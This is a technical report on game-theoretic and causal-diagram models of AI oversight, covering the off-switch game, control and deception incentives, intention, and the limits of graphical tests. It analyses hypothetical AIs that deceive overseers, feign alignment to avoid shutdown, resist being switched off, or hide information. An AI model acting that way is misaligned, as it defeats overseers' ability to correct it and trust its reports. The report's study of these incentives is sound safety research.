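This is the change in utility per unit of information. A negative value means that utility and information move in opposite directions. To make V smooth, Bertschinger and colleagues usually assume that players make mistakes. A player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β · expected utility), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Economists call the result a quantal response equilibrium.

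Their main theorem compares the gradients of V and f, which point in the directions that increase utility and information fastest. If neither gradient is zero, a direction with negative value exists exactly when the gradients don't point the same way. Suppose V increases by 1 for each unit of θ₁ and doesn't depend on θ₂, while f increases by 1 for each unit of either. Lowering θ₁ by 1 and raising θ₂ by 2 then lowers utility by 1 and raises information by 1. Since two gradients almost never line up exactly throughout a region, Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that in almost every game, some change gives a player more information and less utility.

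The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it also applies to a lone agent. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a risk that pays 1 in a good state and −2 in a bad one. The states are equally likely, and the agent sees a noisy signal of the state. Suppose the signal is wrong 10% of the time in each state. A perfectly rational agent takes the risk when the signal is good and averages 0.35. Now suppose the signal is wrong 11% of the time in the bad state and 8.5% of the time in the good one. By the usual measure, mutual information, it carries more information about the state than before (0.540 bits instead of 0.531). But mistakes in the bad state hurt the agent more, and they are now more frequent, so its average falls to 0.3475.

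The harm in this example comes from the change in the signal, not from other players' behavior. The new signal has more bits, but it isn't the old signal with some noise removed. When a change only removes noise, a rational agent acting alone is never worse off, and Bertschinger and colleagues point out that their theorem is consistent with this. Finding harm caused by other players requires looking at what they do.

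For that, Bertschinger and colleagues study a game in which a leader moves first and a follower sees a noisy signal of the leader's move. The payoffs, with the leader's first, come from a 1995 paper by the economist Kyle Bagwell:

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays left | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays right | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower sees nothing, both play right and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, the leader plays left, the follower responds with left, and the follower gets only 2. Bagwell showed that if the follower's observation is even slightly noisy, this outcome is no longer an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. If the leader were certain to play left, the follower would treat any signal of "right" as an error and play left regardless, so the leader could switch to right and get 6.

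Equilibria in which players randomise remain. Bertschinger and colleagues let the signal have a different error rate for each of the leader's moves and set β to 10 for both players. They find that on the branch where the leader has the greatest advantage, there is always some change that would benefit both players while reducing the channel's capacity, the most information the signal could carry. On a neighbouring branch, no such change exists.

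The first of these findings seems to depend on the players making mistakes. If both are perfectly rational, one can solve for the corresponding equilibrium by hand. Let *e* be the chance of a wrong signal after left, *e′* the chance of one after right, and *r* = *e*/(1 − *e′*). The follower gets 2 + *r*/(1 + *r*) and the leader gets 5 − *r*/(1 − *r*). Both payoffs depend only on *r*, and as *r* rises, the follower's payoff rises and the leader's falls, so no change in the noise can help both players.

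Bagwell's argument also applies to push-or-wait. Suppose the overseer sees the AI's move with a small error rate ε, and the AI knows this. An overseer who is sure that the AI will wait treats any signal of a push as an error and intervenes, so the AI does best to wait. The outcome that gives the overseer 3 is therefore an equilibrium with any amount of noise, but it is not subgame perfect when observation is perfect. The equilibrium that gives the overseer 1 also remains under noise. In the mixed equilibrium, the AI pushes with probability ε and the overseer gets 3(1 − ε), so better information helps the overseer in that equilibrium.

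On every branch of this noisy game, slightly better observation is harmless or useful. Better observation does harm only when it removes the last of the noise and the players jump to a different branch. Analyzing small changes can't predict that jump. But I wouldn't rely on the noise to protect an overseer, because the good equilibrium requires the overseer to dismiss a report of a push even when such reports are right 99.9% of the time.

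### Information and the off switch

Information can have surprising effects even when the AI and the overseer want the same thing, which they don't in push-or-wait. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is a simple model of whether an AI will let a human switch it off. The AI can act without permission, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. If the human is rational and knows everything the AI knows, an AI that shares the human's goals never loses anything by waiting.

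*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. Each player sees only part of the situation. They still share a single payoff, waiting costs nothing, and they play only once. Garber and colleagues study when the AI waits, or "defers", under the pairs of policies with the highest payoff.

Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less. The extreme cases might lead us to expect the reverse. There is an optimal pair in which the AI always defers if what it sees adds nothing to what the human sees, and one in which it never defers if what the human sees adds nothing to what the AI sees.

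In one of their examples, the AI has some code for deleting files and the human has a computer. The operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely. The AI sees only the type of code. Running the code gives these payoffs, and not running it gives 0:

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
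| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version. The optimal AI always defers. The human allows the code to run on version 2.0 and refuses on the others, where running it would lose 0.75 on average. The expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If the human can see the whole version number, the optimal AI runs type A code without asking and defers only when the code is of type B. Deferring therefore signals to the human that the code is of type B, which it could not do if the AI always deferred. The human then refuses only on version 1.0, so the code runs in every case except the one that would lose 5, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3.

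If the AI always deferred instead, the human wouldn't know the type of code and would allow it on versions 1.1 and 2.0, for an expected payoff of 7/6. A designer who valued deference for its own sake could still give the human the full version number and require the AI to ask every time. The expected payoff would be only 1/6 below the optimum and still above the original 1. This is worth considering because, as Garber and colleagues note, the payoff in such a model may not capture everything the human cares about, in which case an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise it could be a problem.

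The improvement also depends on reaching the best equilibrium. With the full version number, there is another equilibrium, in which the AI runs type B code without asking and defers only on type A. The human then refuses only on version 1.1, and the expected payoff is 5/6. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Learning the second digit therefore raises the expected payoff by 1/3 in the best equilibrium but lowers it by 1/6 in this one, even though the players' interests are identical. Garber and colleagues cite a theorem from earlier work that information never lowers the payoff in a game with common interests. This example is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the players always find the best pair of policies.

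Garber and colleagues find similar reversals when the AI knows less and when it can say more:

| Change | When the AI defers, before and after | Expected payoff, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Human sees the full version number instead of the first digit | Always; only with type B code | 1; 4/3 |
| AI fixing bugs can no longer tell "some" bugs from "many" | With few or some bugs; only with few | 11/6; 5/3 |
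| AI can send one of two messages instead of none | Always; with a probability that can be as small as one likes | 7.5; 9.75 |

In the second case, an AI that can tell all three levels apart acts alone only when there are many bugs, because fixing them helps both novice and expert programmers. An AI that can't tell "some" from "many" does best by acting alone in both cases, although this occasionally harms an expert's code. So giving an AI less information can make it both less useful and less deferential.

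In the third case, the AI has three possible observations. With two messages, it can tell the human which of the two rare observations it has made, and it acts alone on the common one. With a third message, it could report every observation and go back to always deferring. Limiting what the human can say to the AI can also reduce deference, although one might expect an AI that hears less from the human to ask more often.

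These results hold even if the human infers nothing from the AI's decision to ask. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who decides based only on what they can see. In that case, more information for the AI still never lowers the payoff, but more information for the human now can.

In this variant of the file-deletion game, constructed for this report, showing the human more of the version number lowers the expected payoff. Type A code is worth 0, −4 and 0 on versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and type B code is worth 3, 3 and −5. A human who sees only the first digit allows the code on both 1.x versions, where it is worth 0.5 on average. The AI switches itself off for type A and asks for type B, and the expected payoff is 1. A human who sees the full number refuses on version 1.1, because the average over both types is −0.5 and the human doesn't realise that the AI asks only about type B.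 The expected payoff falls to 0.5. An AI that wanted exactly what this human wants would therefore do better by hiding the second digit.

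## Responding to the other player and controlling the other player

If an AI's reports change what its overseer does, the AI has some control over the overseer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that an advanced AI might manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward, and Everitt and colleagues interpret this as an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour. In a game, the AI can have that incentive only if the overseer responds to the AI.

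### Control depends on the other player's response

Suppose the AI's decision can affect a variable X only through the overseer's decision. In the oversight diagram, X could be the overseer's choice itself or anything that follows from it, such as whether the AI is still running tomorrow. The following argument is constructed for this report. If the overseer's decision rule is fixed and leads to the same choice whatever the AI does, then X is also the same, so X_d = X for every action d. Replacing X with X_d therefore leaves the AI's utility unchanged, so the AI has no instrumental control incentive on X. It can have that incentive only if the overseer's policy responds to something the AI affects.

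When the overseer chooses between continuing and stopping, we can also calculate the size of the effect. Let c(r) be the probability that the overseer continues after report *r*. If the AI writes *r* in state *s*, but the overseer chooses as they would after *r′*, the AI's expected utility changes by

(c(r′) − c(r)) · (UA(s, continue) − UA(s, stop)).

The first factor is how strongly the overseer responds, and the second is how much the AI cares about the choice. The AI has the incentive in state *s* if it cares about the choice in that state and c differs between at least two reports.

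An overseer who ignores every report makes the first factor zero, as in the random-report equilibrium. This removes the incentive but also the oversight. If the reports have any value to the overseer, c(r) must vary between reports under every optimal rule, because otherwise they could do equally well without seeing the reports. The AI then has a control incentive in every state where it cares about the choice. To get oversight without the incentive, a designer needs either an AI that doesn't care what the overseer chooses or an overseer who relies on evidence the AI can't affect.

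Whether a player has an incentive to control the overseer depends on how the overseer actually behaves, which can differ from what the overseer has an incentive to do. In the hiring-game equilibrium where the firm favours graduates without gaining from it, workers have an instrumental control incentive on the firm's decision, even though the firm has no response incentive on going to university.

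### Honest and dishonest influence

When an overseer responds to what an AI does, the AI can influence the overseer's decisions, honestly or dishonestly. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes a game in which an AI is aligned or unaligned with equal probability. The AI knows which it is, but its human overseer doesn't. The AI either helps or refuses, and the human sees this and decides whether to switch it off.

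An aligned AI gets 1 for helping and −1 for refusing, and these payoffs are reversed for an unaligned AI. Either type also gains 10 if the human leaves it on and loses 10 if the human switches it off. The human gets 1 for leaving an aligned AI on or switching an unaligned one off, and −1 otherwise.

In the equilibrium that Ward and colleagues analyse, the AI always helps, and the human would switch it off only if it refused. An aligned AI gets 11 and an unaligned one gets 9, but the unaligned AI would get −9 if it refused to help. Both types have an instrumental control incentive on the human's choice, because each would lose 20 if the human reacted as though it had refused. The incentive is the same size for both, although only the unaligned AI's behaviour gives the human the wrong impression.

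This incentive is present in every Nash equilibrium of the game. Suppose the human's probability of leaving the AI on differed by less than 0.1 between the two actions. That difference would be worth less than 2 to the AI, and each type gains 2 by taking the action it prefers. Aligned AIs would therefore help and unaligned ones would refuse, so the human would do best to always leave the AI on after one action and never after the other. This contradicts the assumption, so the probabilities must differ by at least 0.1 in every equilibrium.

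Yet the human learns nothing from the AI's action in any of these equilibria, because both types act alike. In some of them, neither type helps, because the human would be more likely to switch off an AI that did. The human's average payoff is 0, the same as without seeing the action, but it could be 1 if the two types acted differently. So a responsive overseer is necessary for useful reports but doesn't guarantee them.

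### Influencing an action and influencing a policy

So far, the AI has influenced what the overseer does under a fixed rule, which is a path in the ordinary diagram, such as report → choice. The AI's policy can also affect which rule the overseer adopts. For example, if the AI's reports are usually false, a sensible overseer stops trusting them. In the mechanised graph, this influence runs from one decision rule, Π_R, to the other, Π_C.

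A player in a Nash equilibrium doesn't act on its influence over the other players' policies, because the equilibrium condition holds those policies fixed. The AI may know that a more honest policy would have led the overseer to adopt a more trusting rule, but when it considers changing its own policy, it assumes the overseer's rule will stay the same.

Calculus makes the difference explicit. Suppose a number *a* describes the AI's policy and a number *o* describes the overseer's, and let V(a, o) be the AI's expected utility. Let b(a) be the overseer's best response to *a*. If everything is smooth and the best policies aren't at the edge of their range, a Nash player chooses *a* so that

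∂V/∂a = 0,

with *o* held fixed. A player who took the overseer's adjustment into account would instead choose *a* so that

∂V/∂a + (∂V/∂o) · b′(a) = 0.

The extra term is the influence on the overseer's policy. A player who moves first by publicly committing to a policy takes this term into account.

Whether an influence is of the first or second kind can depend on how much time the diagram covers. Suppose an overseer checks a sample of the AI's reports each month and uses the results to decide how much to trust it the next month. In a diagram of a single month, that trust is part of the overseer's rule, which the AI takes as given. In a diagram of a whole year, report → record of checks → later choice is an ordinary path. The single-agent tests then show that the graph admits an incentive to influence the overseer's later choices, for example by building up trust. A diagram of one interaction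 can therefore omit an important incentive when the AI deals with the same overseer repeatedly.

Ward and colleagues define an "influence incentive" that lets the other players adapt. In a Nash equilibrium, an agent has this incentive on a variable if it has some policy that is *not* a best response and that would change the variable's behaviour, however the other players best responded to it. They build two further definitions on this one:

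- **Signalling incentive:** the agent has an influence incentive on another player's decision, but would not have one in any equilibrium if that player could see a certain fact.
- **Deception incentive:** the agent has a signalling incentive, and the other player would behave differently if they saw the fact while the agent's policy stayed the same.

In the switch-off game, the relevant fact is whether the AI is aligned. If the AI revealed this through its actions, the human would switch it off half the time, so the AI has an influence incentive. A human who could already see whether the AI is aligned would ignore its actions, so the AI also has a signalling incentive. That human would switch off unaligned AIs, which doesn't happen in the equilibrium, so the AI has a deception incentive too.

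Unlike an instrumental control incentive, these incentives don't require the agent to benefit from its influence. Ward and colleagues adapt an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which an AI reports on whether a diamond is in a vault. The AI gets a payoff of 1 for giving precise coordinates that the human can't understand and 0 for a plain answer. The human gets 1 for guessing correctly whether the diamond is there. In every equilibrium, the AI gives coordinates and the human guesses blindly.

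By these definitions, the AI has a deception incentive, because if it answered plainly, the human would learn to use the answer. But the human's guess doesn't affect the AI's utility, so the AI can't have an instrumental control incentive on that guess. Calling this an incentive to deceive is misleading, since the AI gains nothing from the human's confusion. Ward and colleagues describe it as deception as a side effect, and suggest using control incentives to distinguish such cases from intentional deception.

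These definitions are relative to a Nash equilibrium, and in one example the AI has a deception incentive in some equilibria but not in others. An AI decides whether to pass an intelligence report to a human, who wants to launch a nuclear strike only if an attack is coming. The AI wants to prevent any launch and doesn't know what the report contains. If the chance of an attack is 50%, a human without the report has no reason to prefer launching or holding back, so either choice can be part of an equilibrium. The AI does best to pass the report on if the human would launch without it, and to withhold it if the human would hold back. It has a deception incentive only in the second case.

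### The assistance game with earlier moves fixed

Hammond and colleagues analyse an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the human and the robot both act at each step and their actions help determine the next state. The robot sees the human's actions but not the rewards. Hammond and colleagues treat both players' first actions and the human's second action as already taken, so only the robot's second action remains to be chosen.

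As explained earlier, the graph admits a response incentive on the human's preferences. (The paper prints the test's condition for discarding useless observations the wrong way round, but the conclusion is right.) The graph also admits an instrumental control incentive on the final state, because of the path

robot's second action → final state → final reward.

Both incentives are desirable here, since the robot should act on what the human wants and should try to bring about a good outcome.

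Fixing the earlier moves hides any incentive the robot had to influence the human. Nothing the human does comes after the robot's last action, so the test can't find such an incentive there. But we can apply the same test to the robot's *first* action, treating the other decisions as chance nodes. The diagram then has the path

robot's first action → second state → human's second action → final state → final reward.

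The graph therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on the human's second action. In the model, influencing that action serves the reward that both players share. But a real system's reward may not match what the human wants, and this incentive could then be the most important one.

The human's reasons for acting are also hidden. In the following example, constructed for this report, a human prefers formal writing with probability 0.6 and casual writing with probability 0.4. The human first writes a short note, and the robot reads it and then writes a long document in one of the two styles. Both players receive the same payoff, which is the sum of two parts:

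| | Human prefers formal | Human prefers casual |
|---|---|---|
| Formal note | 1 | 1 |
| Casual note | 0 | 0.5 |
| Document in the preferred style | 2 | 2 |
| Document in the other style | 0 | 0 |

In one equilibrium, the human writes the note in their preferred style and the robot copies it. The average payoff is 0.6 · 3 + 0.4 · 2.5 = 2.8. The robot has a response incentive on the human's preferences. A human who prefers casual writing gives up 0.5 on the note to get the right document, so the human also controls the robot.

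In another equilibrium, the human always writes a formal note and the robot always writes a formal document. The average payoff is 1 + 0.6 · 2 = 2.2. The robot has no response incentive on the preferences, and the human can't influence the robot. If we treat the note as already written and look only at the robot's decision, the diagram is the same for both equilibria. To tell the equilibria apart, we need the human's rule for choosing the note, which depends on how the human expected the robot to respond.

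### Intention

An instrumental control incentive means that an agent's effect on a variable matters to its utility, but not necessarily that the agent acted in order to have that effect. To define intention in games, Hammond and colleagues adapt a definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, holding the other players' policies fixed at those in a given policy profile. The central idea is that an agent acted for the sake of an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. The definition also requires the outcome to be the best one possible under the action.

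In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) object to that last requirement. They imagine a recommender whose goal is to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running. This is the best possible result for the recommender, but the recommender can't cause it. Under the older definition, the recommender intends the user to watch only in the cases where they fall asleep.

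Their own definition drops the requirement. Suppose an agent follows policy π and could have followed π̂ instead. Let Y be a set of variables, and let U_{Y_π} be the agent's utility when these variables are held at the values they would have under π. The agent intentionally causes those values if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π}]

and Y contains nothing unnecessary for this to hold. The full definition holds the variables fixed only in certain random circumstances, and again no more of these than necessary. This prevents an outcome from counting as intended when it would have happened anyway.

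For example, a robot sent to fetch coffee may resist being switched off on the way. If it were certain to stay on, it could fetch the coffee without resisting, so it resists with the intention of staying on. By contrast, someone who burns down a garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process doesn't intend to destroy the car. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, they would have no less reason to start the fire.

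Intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical test, which requires a directed path from the decision through the variable to utility. For every graph with such a path, some model has an intended outcome. But intention and instrumental control incentives can differ within a particular model. When the recommender from earlier has no profile and an audience that is one-third partisan, it shows outrage, which gets 6 clicks, only because outrage changes opinions, and it has an instrumental control incentive on opinions.

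By the 2024 definition, though, the recommender doesn't intend to change opinions. If opinions were guaranteed to change as they do under outrage, half the audience would be partisan and news would get 5 clicks, which is still fewer than the 6 from outrage. The recommender doesn't meet the definition because partisan opinions are valuable to it only in combination with outrage. Someone who used this definition to check a system for intentions would miss a form of manipulation that a check for control incentives would find.

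The definition suggests a useful experiment. If an agent stops doing something once an outcome is guaranteed, the outcome was probably part of its reason for doing it. Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4. When a user described a possible heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 gave advice about aspirin instead, which suggests that it had intended to get the user an ambulance.

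The experiment can also mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but more likely the added sentence made the request look more dangerous.

The 2024 definition covers agents that make a single decision. To use it in a game where each player decides once, we can fix the other players' rules as before. In the switch-off game, we can compare always helping with an honest policy, under which the AI helps only if it is aligned. Always helping earns the AI 10 on average, and the honest policy earns 1. If the human were certain to leave the AI on anyway, the honest policy would earn 11. The AI therefore helps with the intention of staying on, but only when it is unaligned, because an aligned AI would help under either policy.

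### Deception

*Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Ward, Everitt and others, uses intention to define deception in structural causal games. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise the definition. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
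3. S does not believe it.

"Belief" here describes behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would act differently after observing that the proposition was false. These definitions are all relative to a policy profile, and intention also depends on the alternative policy used for comparison. The next table, worked out for this report, applies the definition to the equilibrium of the switch-off game in which the AI always helps.

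| | AI is aligned | AI is unaligned |
|---|---|---|
| AI has an instrumental control incentive on the human's choice | Yes | Yes |
| AI intends the human to leave it on | No | Yes |
| Human falsely believes that the AI is aligned | No | Yes |
| AI deceives the human | No | Yes |

Unlike the control incentive, the definition separates honest from dishonest influence here. Oddly, though, the human counts as believing that the AI is aligned only because they leave it on. After seeing the AI help, they still think it is only 50% likely to be aligned. People would not usually say that someone who knowingly takes a gamble was deceived when it goes badly.

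Not every false belief involves deception. In the random-report equilibrium, the overseer continues in risky states as though they were safe, but the AI can't affect that choice and so doesn't intentionally cause it.

Sahbane and colleagues compare two ways of training an AI not to deceive. The first removes the arrow from the AI's decision to the other player's decision during training, so the AI learns as though nobody would respond to it. The other player can still respond after training. This could provide oversight without teaching the AI to exploit it.

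The method works in their first game, which resembles the switch-off game. A player who is usually strong but sometimes weak either defends or retreats. An opponent sees the action and then decides whether to attack. Without the arrow, the player cares only about which action suits its type, so it behaves honestly, defending when strong and retreating when weak.

In their second game, the AI sees a number from 0 to 2, and a human who can't see it bets on what it is after reading the AI's message. The AI usually benefits when the human is right, but one time in ten it benefits more from a particular wrong answer. Without the arrow, nothing the AI writes affects its utility, so it has no reason to write anything informative and learns nothing. The human then has to guess and has a one-in-three chance of being right. With the arrow, a human who trusted the AI would be right nine times in ten,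 even if the AI lied whenever it benefited from lying. Removing all influence on the human can therefore be worse for the human than tolerating some deception.

The second method, shielding, leaves the arrow in place. It checks each improved policy for deception and adopts only those that pass. In both games, the AI learned the best honest policy, but the games are very small. The method checks every possible circumstance, which would be impractical in larger games, and it must start from a policy known to be safe.

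Shielding also depends on the other player's policy, which Sahbane and colleagues hold fixed during training. If the AI trained with an overseer who ignored its reports, it couldn't intentionally cause the overseer's choices. No reporting policy would then count as deceptive, so even one that produced many false reports would pass the check. The same policy could deceive the overseer if they later began to trust the reports.

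## What the graph alone can rule out in a game

Shielding works only if we know how the overseer will behave. The graphical tests for the four incentives use only the graph's arrows, so they could be useful in a game, where we often can't predict which policies the players will settle on. But Everitt and colleagues proved these tests valid for an agent acting alone, and some premises of their proofs can fail in a game.

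### While the other players' policies stay fixed

Suppose the AI makes one decision. For any policy profile, we can, as before, turn the other players' decisions into chance nodes and delete their utility nodes, leaving the remaining arrows unchanged. The deleted nodes were unobserved and had nothing downstream of them, so every path through them was already blocked. Deleting them therefore doesn't change which of the remaining variables are d-separated.

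This leaves a single-agent model in which the overseer's decision rule is one of the probability tables. The soundness proofs work for any tables, so if a test rules out an incentive, the AI lacks it relative to every policy profile, and therefore in every equilibrium of any kind. This holds even if the overseer is irrational or badly mistaken about what the AI wants. The argument is a short step from the published proofs, but it is not taken from the literature.

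For example, if we remove the arrow from the state to the AI's utility in the oversight diagram, the AI cares only about what the overseer chooses. Two paths still connect the state to the AI's utility. The AI's report blocks the first, S → R → C → UA, and the overseer's utility, an unobserved collider, blocks the second, S → UO ← C → UA. The state is therefore nonrequisite. In every equilibrium of every game on this graph, the AI gains nothing from seeing or controlling the state and has no response incentive on it. The graph still allows an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's choice.

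This relies on the best-response reading of "incentive". The proof for response incentives shows only that *some* optimal policy ignores the nonrequisite observations, and in an equilibrium the AI may be playing a different optimal policy. The test for instrumental control incentives doesn't have this limitation, because its proof works for any policy, optimal or not.

### Some equilibrium of some game

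A weak version of completeness also carries over to games, by another argument made here. If the single-agent test doesn't rule out an incentive for the AI, then by completeness the AI has that incentive in some single-agent model on the graph. In that model, the overseer's decision is a chance node with some probability table. If we turn that node back into a decision and give the overseer a constant payoff, the overseer is indifferent between all policies, so following the table is a best response. If the AI plays one of its optimal policies, the result is a Nash equilibrium in which the AI has the incentive.

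The result is weak because the overseer in this construction has no preferences. The construction also fails if we know in advance, for example, that the AI and the overseer share a single payoff, because we then can't make one player's payoff constant without making the other's constant too.

More importantly, the result doesn't show that some game has the incentive in *every* equilibrium, and for some graphs no such game exists. The original oversight diagram is one of these graphs, even though it admits the incentive. The report affects nobody's payoff directly, so every game on the diagram has a random-report equilibrium like the one in the report game. In that equilibrium, the AI has no instrumental control incentive on the overseer's choice.

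Adding an arrow from the report to the AI's utility changes this. The switch-off game from the previous section has such an arrow, because the AI's payoff depends directly on whether it helps. In that game, the incentive is present in every Nash equilibrium. The single-agent test gives the same result for both graphs. It is complete for whether an incentive can occur in some equilibrium, but not for whether it can occur in all of them.

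### The referral game

So far, the other players' policies have stayed fixed. If they know about a change and adapt to it, the test for value of information is no longer sound, as the following example, constructed for this report, shows.

An overseer has a case that belongs with either team 1 or team 2, with equal probability. The AI names one of the teams in a report. The overseer then refers the case to team 1, refers it to team 2 or keeps it, which is the default. The AI earns 1 for any referral, whichever team is right. Its payoff comes first:

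| | Team 1 is right | Team 2 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to team 1 | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Refer to team 2 | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |
| Keep the case | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The graph is the oversight diagram without the arrow from the state to the AI's utility. As shown above, the test rules out any value to the AI in seeing which team is right.

If the AI can't see this, its report carries no information. Referring the case to either team would earn the overseer −0.5 on average, so the overseer keeps the case and the AI gets 0. This is true in every equilibrium, because if some report led to a referral, the AI would always send that report, and the overseer would then do better to ignore it.

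Now suppose the AI can see which team is right, and the overseer knows this. In one equilibrium, the AI names the right team, the overseer follows the report, and both get 1. The AI has no reason to lie because it gets 1 for either referral. Seeing which team is right has raised its payoff from 0 to 1. In another equilibrium, the reports are meaningless and the AI still gets 0. The pre-policy value is therefore 1 or 0, depending on which equilibrium the players reach.

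The test is still correct about secret changes. If the AI secretly gained access to the state, the overseer would still keep every case, so the AI would be no better off. If the AI secretly lost access, the overseer would still follow its reports, so the AI would be no worse off, although half of the referrals would now be wrong.

The proof of soundness replaces the AI's policy with one that always acts as though the state had one particular value, such as always naming team 1. The AI does no worse under this policy as long as the overseer still follows its reports. But an overseer who knew of this policy would keep every case. The AI would therefore benefit from openly asking for access to information that the test classifies as having no value to it.

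One might object that the truthful equilibrium depends on an exact tie, since the AI is equally happy with either referral. Suppose a referral to team 2 earns it only 0.9. If the overseer followed every report, the AI would always name team 1, so honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium. But there is an equilibrium in which both players randomise:

- The AI names team 1 whenever team 1 is right, and half the time when team 2 is right.
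- The overseer always follows a report that names team 2. If the report names team 1, the overseer follows it 90% of the time and otherwise keeps the case.

Either report then earns the AI 0.9, so the AI is willing to randomise. When the report names team 1, that team is right with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. Following the report then earns the overseer 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · (−2) = 0 on average, the same as keeping the case, so the overseer is willing to randomise too. A report that names team 2 is always correct. Across both reports, the overseer averages 0.25 and the AI gets 0.9, compared with 0 for the AI if it couldn't see the state.

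Economists call costless, unverifiable messages "cheap talk". *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies which payoffs a sender can get in equilibrium when its payoff, like the AI's here, depends only on what the receiver does. A payoff at least as high as the sender would get without communicating is possible in equilibrium exactly when some way of revealing information would allow the sender at least that payoff after every message. In the modified referral game, revealing everything would give the AI 1 after one message and 0.9 after the other, so 0.9 is possible in equilibrium. The value of information to a sender who doesn't care about the state is therefore a general feature of cheap talk and doesn't depend on the numbers chosen here.

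### The other tests when players adapt

The other three tests also fail when players adapt. In each case below, the graph lacks the path that the single-agent test requires. The first three cases start from the referral game with an AI that can't see the state, and the last comes from the commitment game discussed earlier.

| Incentive that the test rules out | What happens when the others know |
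|---|---|
| Value to the AI of seeing the state | Its payoff can rise from 0 to 1 |
| Value to the AI of controlling the state | If it openly makes team 1 the right team, the overseer refers every case there, and the AI's payoff rises from 0 to 1 |
| Overseer's response incentive on the state | If someone announces that team 1 is right, the overseer refers the case instead of keeping it |
| Leader's instrumental control incentive on the follower's choice | If the leader publicly commits to bottom, the follower switches to right, and the leader's payoff rises from 2 to 3 |

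The mechanised graph shows how a change can affect the AI's utility when the ordinary graph has no path. In the second case, the state's probability table affects the overseer's decision rule, which affects the overseer's choice and so the AI's utility.

This suggests a condition, derived here for games in which each player decides once, under which the single-agent tests for value of information and value of control remain sound. The condition is that the mechanised graph has no directed path from whatever changes to another player's decision rule. For value of control, the variable's own probability table changes. For value of information, the agent's decision rule changes because it can now use the new observation, so the new arrow must be added to the graph before checking for paths. If there is no such path, the other players' best responses are the same before and after the change,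 so their policies can be held fixed, provided the players don't move to a different equilibrium.

We can use the two d-separation tests given earlier to draw the mechanised graph for players who choose best responses. Hammond and colleagues also describe how to derive such tests for other assumptions about how players choose. To derive a test, we list the probabilities that determine which decision rules a player would accept, then use d-separation to find which mechanisms can change any of those probabilities.

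The condition is quite demanding, because under best responses the AI's rule is relevant to any overseer who reads its reports. But by Koller and Milch's narrower standard, the rule is irrelevant to an overseer who can see the state directly, as in the earlier log example. In the referral game, an overseer who sees the state and acts sensibly in every situation sends every case to the right team, whatever the AI writes. The AI gets 1 whether or not it can see the state, so it gains nothing from access, even if everyone knows it has it.

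### Four reasons to care about a decision

Another approach is to design a graphical test for games from the start. *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* (Pfeffer and Gal, 2007) asked what a MAID must look like for a player to care about a decision. A player cares if, after some observation, two of its actions would give it different expected utilities. Pfeffer and Gal identified four "reasoning patterns" that can give a player A a reason to care. The informal version here follows *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2012). D is A's decision, and B is another player.

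| Pattern | How A benefits | What the graph must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | A's action affects A's payoff without going through another player's decision | A directed path from D to A's utility with no other decision on it |
| Manipulation | A's action changes B's payoffs, so B acts differently | A path from D to B's decision and on to A's utility, and a path from D to B's utility that avoids B's decision |
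| Signalling | A's action tells B something A knows | A path from D to B's decision and on to A's utility, and a fact upstream of D that is connected to both players' utilities |
| Revealing or denying | A's action determines how much B can find out | A path from D to B's decision and on to A's utility, and something B observes that depends on both D and a fact B cares about |

The last two patterns differ in what A has to know. An AI that chooses how detailed its activity log is can reveal or deny information without knowing what the log will contain.

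Pfeffer and Gal prove that if a player cares about a decision, at least one of the four patterns is present. Conversely, if a pattern is present, some probabilities and payoffs make the player care. But the first result assumes that all players use "well-distinguishing" strategies, meaning that their choices never depend on information irrelevant to their own decisions. At least one Nash equilibrium always meets this requirement, so the assumption is harmless for someone who only wants to find an equilibrium.

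None of the four patterns covers the AI's decision in the referral game. The report affects both players' payoffs only through the overseer's choice, so there is no direct effect and no manipulation. The AI knows which team is right and the overseer would like to know, but the answer doesn't affect the AI's payoff, so there is no signalling. The overseer sees only the report, so the AI can't open or close any other source of information. Restoring just the arrow from the state to the AI's utility would create the signalling pattern.

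This analysis leaves out the truthful equilibrium because it isn't well-distinguishing. The AI reports differently in the two states even though it gains nothing by doing so. A small addition to the game shows that the theorem needs this assumption. Suppose the AI can also send a blank report, after which the overseer keeps the case. Truthful reporting is still an equilibrium. The AI now cares what it writes, because naming a team earns it 1 and a blank report earns it 0, but the graph still contains none of the four patterns.

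### Simplifying a game and losing equilibria

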